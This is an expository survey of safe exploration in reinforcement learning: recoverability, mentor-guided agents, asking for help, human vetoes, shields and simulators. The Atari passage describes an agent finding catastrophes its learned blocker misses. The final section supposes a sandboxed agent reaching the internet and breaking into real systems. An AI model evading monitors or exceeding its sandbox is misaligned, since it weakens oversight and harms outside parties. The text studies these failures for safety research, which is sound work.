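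Leike and colleagues define recoverability for much more general environments. They compare an agent that has always acted optimally with one that has acted as badly as possible for t steps and acts optimally afterwards. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the two agents' expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows. In such an environment, and with a suitable discount function, an agent that learns to act optimally has sublinear regret, which means that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that loses 1 point at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 points in its first million steps. An agent in a trap can lose up to 1 point at every step afterwards, so its average loss need not shrink.

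Recoverability is a strong condition when the discount factor is constant, because a 50-step journey back always takes up the same share of the future the agent cares about. The condition becomes easier to meet if the agent plans further and further ahead, as with Bayes-optimal agents.

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. For repeated one-step choices, it is enough to assume that rewards have a lower limit. For longer tasks, researchers usually assume that the environment restarts after each episode or that the agent can reach every state from every other. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) requires only that some optimal policy would keep visiting every state, whereas earlier work often required this of every policy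 the agent might use. Even this weaker condition rules out traps, because a policy that entered one could not return to the other states.

Many real environments don't satisfy such conditions, as Moldovan and Abbeel observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their method limits the agent to exploration policies that, according to its current beliefs, keep the probability of being able to return above a chosen level. The agent could then explore freely wherever it can undo the results. This protection depends on the accuracy of those beliefs, and finding all the safe policies is computationally intractable in general.

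Liaw and Plaut show that a single careless trial can have an infinite expected loss. In each round of their model, an agent sees a new situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The reward for acting can fall steadily as situations become less familiar. An agent that always acts in the first round then has an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from familiar ones infinite.

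Their own algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. Its average loss per round shrinks to zero if the situations all come from the same distribution. But its bound on the total loss grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so the result is most useful when there are few features. They prove that no method can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is very unfamiliar.

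Caution also reduces reward when the danger is small. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a choice between two options, one of which offered more reward but could be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that initially and wrongly believed the world was mostly safe chose the trap repeatedly, and Thompson sampling reduced their losses only slightly. An infra-Bayesian agent, which doesn't commit to a single probability for the dangerous hypothesis and prepares for the worst, avoided the trap. But in a fairly safe world, it lost substantially more reward than the other agents.

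An agent can't always find out by experiment which kind of world it is in. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which one of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. Without prior information the agent can only guess, and the harm may already be done by the time a trial shows which action is which.

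## Exploring with a mentor, a veto or a simulator

An agent facing Heaven or Hell has to guess only if nobody can tell it which action is which, and often somebody can. For example, a pilot who has never crashed still knows that a steep dive near the ground is fatal. Researchers have tried several ways of using such knowledge to give an agent evidence about actions it hasn't tried. The methods differ mainly in what somebody has to know about the danger beforehand.

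### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee so that it never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets a mentor act in its place. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust.

Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. Let G be the expected information gain from letting the mentor act for the next m steps. It measures how far Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would shift on average, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each m, Mentee calculates

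min(1, η G / m),

where η sets how readily it defers. The probability of deferring is a weighted average of these numbers over all values of m, using recent values of G as well as the current one. With η at 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits per step contributes 20%.

This probability shrinks to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Once watching the mentor brings no more information, Mentee accurately predicts what the mentor's policy would earn. It would switch if its own policy earned less, so in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and may do better. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy.

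The dogmatic prior described earlier would not necessarily trap such an agent, because the mentor may sometimes depart from the favoured policy, and a single reward afterwards would rule out the punishing world. If the mentor never departs from it, the false belief can survive, and the theorem guarantees only that Mentee will do as well as the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a grid of 100 squares. Some squares had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing where the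 traps were.

Even a perfectly safe mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues note that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this remaining danger. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

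Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 in every model, and a new action has these values:

| Model | Probability | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.9 |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 |
| Third | 8% | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 2% | 0 |

With β at 85%, the agent keeps the first two models, and the new action's worst case is 0.8, so it takes that action. Raising β to 95% adds the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0.1, so the agent stays with the familiar action. The agent also draws a pair of models at random, one of the world and one of the mentor, and defers to the mentor if the mentor would do much better under that pair. It also defers when everything it could do has a worst case of zero.

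Like Mentee, this agent comes to do at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less. It also has a safety guarantee. For any event that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the starting weight of the true model. The proof uses a punishing world like the one in the dogmatic prior, with the event as its trigger, and c is the ratio of its weight to the true model's. As before, this ratio stays the same until the trigger occurs. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the punishing world among its models, and causing the event has a worst case of zero.

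Cohen and Hutter rely on such a punishing world for every unprecedented event, so designers don't have to list the disasters or even be able to describe them. Designers do need a mentor who won't cause a disaster and a β very close to 1. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.995%, and with a β of 95% the formula gives no guarantee.

The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent running the chemical plant would probably never be the first to shut it down, though it might hand control to the mentor during an emergency. Cohen and Hutter present no experiment, and one could run the agent exactly only with a very simple set of models.

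### Learning from an advisor which actions are safe

Mentee and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed to match their mentors' performance only in the long run. For a more restricted setting, Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved limits on how much an agent loses and how often it needs help. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with more than some small probability, so an advisor who picks at random among the safe actions would meet both conditions.

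The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one hypothesis at a time by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor. The agent removes a hypothesis from the list when its probability becomes very low.

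For a discount factor γ, the agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Its total loss grows at most as the ¾ power of that horizon, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the ¼ power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total loss grows 1,000 times and the number of delegations about 10 times, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth. Both bounds also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and they hold only for environments with finitely many states.

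Without such restrictions, an agent may have to keep asking for help forever. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes do no lasting harm.

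*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states. Its agent asks for help in states unlike any it has seen. The agent needs no advance knowledge of the environment, but it does need a measure of similarity under which what it learned in one state applies to nearby ones. The average loss per step and the rate of asking both shrink to zero, but the bound on the loss shrinks more slowly when states take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the bound on the total loss after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the bound on the average loss per step after a million steps is about 0.03 with one number and 0.53 with ten.

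### When the information seems worth the risk

An agent without a mentor could choose to experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, as Demski prefers in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Suppose an untried action brings a total gain of 100 if it is good and a loss of 10,000 if it is a trap. Trying it is worthwhile if the probability of a trap is below about 1%. If the action is harmless but the agent puts that probability at 5%, it never tries the action, so it never discovers its mistake. If the action is a trap but the agent puts the probability at 0.1%, it tries the action and loses 10,000.

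This rule therefore works well when the agent is wrong about how useful an action is but roughly right about how dangerous it is. It fails when the agent is wrong about the danger. Demski mentions human feedback about traps as a possible extension, which would again rely on someone else's knowledge.

### Staying where return is possible

An agent can also explore only places it can probably return from, as Moldovan and Abbeel propose in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They show that the agent has to rely on a single return policy, so the existence of a way back isn't enough. If the only way back is on the left in one plausible map and on the right in another, and the agent can't tell which map is correct, it may go the wrong way.

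They simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars of two kilometres by one for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed, measured as a reduction in entropy:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
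| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. It learned less than the most cautious of the others, which suggests that safety does not always reduce how much a rover learns. A rover that checked its return route only against the average of its beliefs did just as badly.

The rover could measure slopes from a distance, so it could learn about a move without making it. It also started with satellite height data and the correct rule for which slopes it could climb. A rover that didn't know loose sand could trap its wheels would have found a route home on its map and still got stuck.

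The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) needs a starting set of states and actions already known to be safe. It extends the set step by step, assuming that safety changes gradually between similar states.

### Human vetoes

A person can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions before they take effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with three Atari games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophic. A person watched for about four and a half hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of training.

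In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

Road Runner was harder, because the character can die in many ways and the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The first blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a way to die at the very top of the screen that the blocker did not recognise. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker, deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

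The blocker has the same weakness as a value network, because it has to judge actions unlike those in its training data. An agent that gains reward from a certain kind of catastrophe will tend to find the cases the blocker misjudges.

Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes, but were not blocked from causing them, never stopped completely. In Pong, the probability that a trained agent assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Once an agent avoids an action, its new data contain few examples of it, and further training on other data can undo what it learned. Agents attempted fewer catastrophes when the researchers switched learning off.

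Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time required:

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Rarer catastrophes take longer to teach. If the agent had attempted one only once in 100,000 observations, as it did after learning to avoid them, the same training set would have taken about 110 days.

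Vetoing is also harder for a person than mentoring. A mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, but someone with a veto has to recognise the agent's dangerous proposals in time to block them. The Atari catastrophes could all be avoided at the last moment, but in many real accidents the decisive mistake comes much earlier.

Researchers are still trying to reduce how much humans need to intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to return control. A person remains ready to intervene as a last safeguard.

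### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high. In the simulated tasks in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program calculates the shield from a model of the environment before training starts. In a task where the agent could slip into lava, shielded agents committed only a few safety violations, while unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

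In most real problems, nobody has an exact model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assumed only that designers know which states are unsafe and which outcomes each action can have. Their system estimates the probabilities of those outcomes from the agent's experience and updates the shield regularly. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps, even under the worst plausible estimates. If no action passes, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

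In the two tasks where unshielded agents did worst, the final policies compared as follows, averaged over 100 runs:

| Task | Unsafe episodes, no shield | Unsafe episodes, learned shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two roads | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |

The unshielded agents also received penalties for unsafe outcomes, but frequent rewards outweighed them. In the second task, an agent with a shield based on the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. Poor estimates therefore caused much of the loss in reward with the learned shield. In most of the five tasks, agents with the learned shield had about as many violations during training as agents with the shield based on the true probabilities.

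The learned shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data. Brorholt and colleagues found that it could therefore block the experience needed to correct it. They let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it acted at random, which reintroduces forced exploration and its risks.

The most cautious shields were not always the safest. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early. As data on that route accumulated, it looked safer than the less explored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent there even though a safer route might have existed. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the shield enforces the avoidance.

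A shield also needs to look far enough ahead. In the task with two roads, the agent chooses a road once and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield.

Another type of shield relies on a learned estimate of future harm. *ProSh* (2025) gives a guarantee that weakens by γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error in that estimate and γ is the discount factor for harm. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 could mean 0.99 more harm than the limit allows. For estimates stored in a table, the error shrinks to zero if the agent explores enough, but a shield restricts exploration.

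*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by starting from a cautious policy that is already safe. The agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm from taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. It explores as long as the total stays within a budget. With a budget of 10 and harm so far of 4, it goes ahead if the forecast is 5 and switches to the cautious policy if the forecast is 7. The forecast is higher where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain.

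They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates cover its actual errors, and that small changes in state or action have limited effects. In their tests, which included physical hardware, the method was substantially safer and earned more reward than competing methods.

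### Simulators and sandboxes

Wendl and colleagues' agent tries its riskier ideas only inside its learned model. A simulator allows this on a larger scale, because an agent can crash a simulated car a million times. But the resulting evidence is about the simulator, and it applies to the real world only as far as the simulator matches it.

That agreement is hardest to check for the actions that matter most here, the ones nobody has taken, because engineers have no records of their results to compare with the simulator's predictions. In the earlier example, a sepsis simulator fitted to patients who all received vasopressors could predict either 10% or 60% survival without the drug and match the records equally well. Long training can make this worse, since an agent that searches for the highest simulated reward will tend to find actions whose rewards the simulator overestimates. Saunders and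 colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

Some simulators and test environments also run on computers that could reach the outside world, so they have to be isolated from it. Suppose an agent is practising cybersecurity tasks on imitation servers, but a configuration mistake has left its computer connected to the internet. The agent could then break into a real system and cause harm, even if it never acted at random and only pursued the task it was given.

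Cutting the connection altogether makes the environment safer to explore but less like the one where people will use the agent. An agent trained there gets no direct evidence about how real websites, and the people behind them, respond to what it does.
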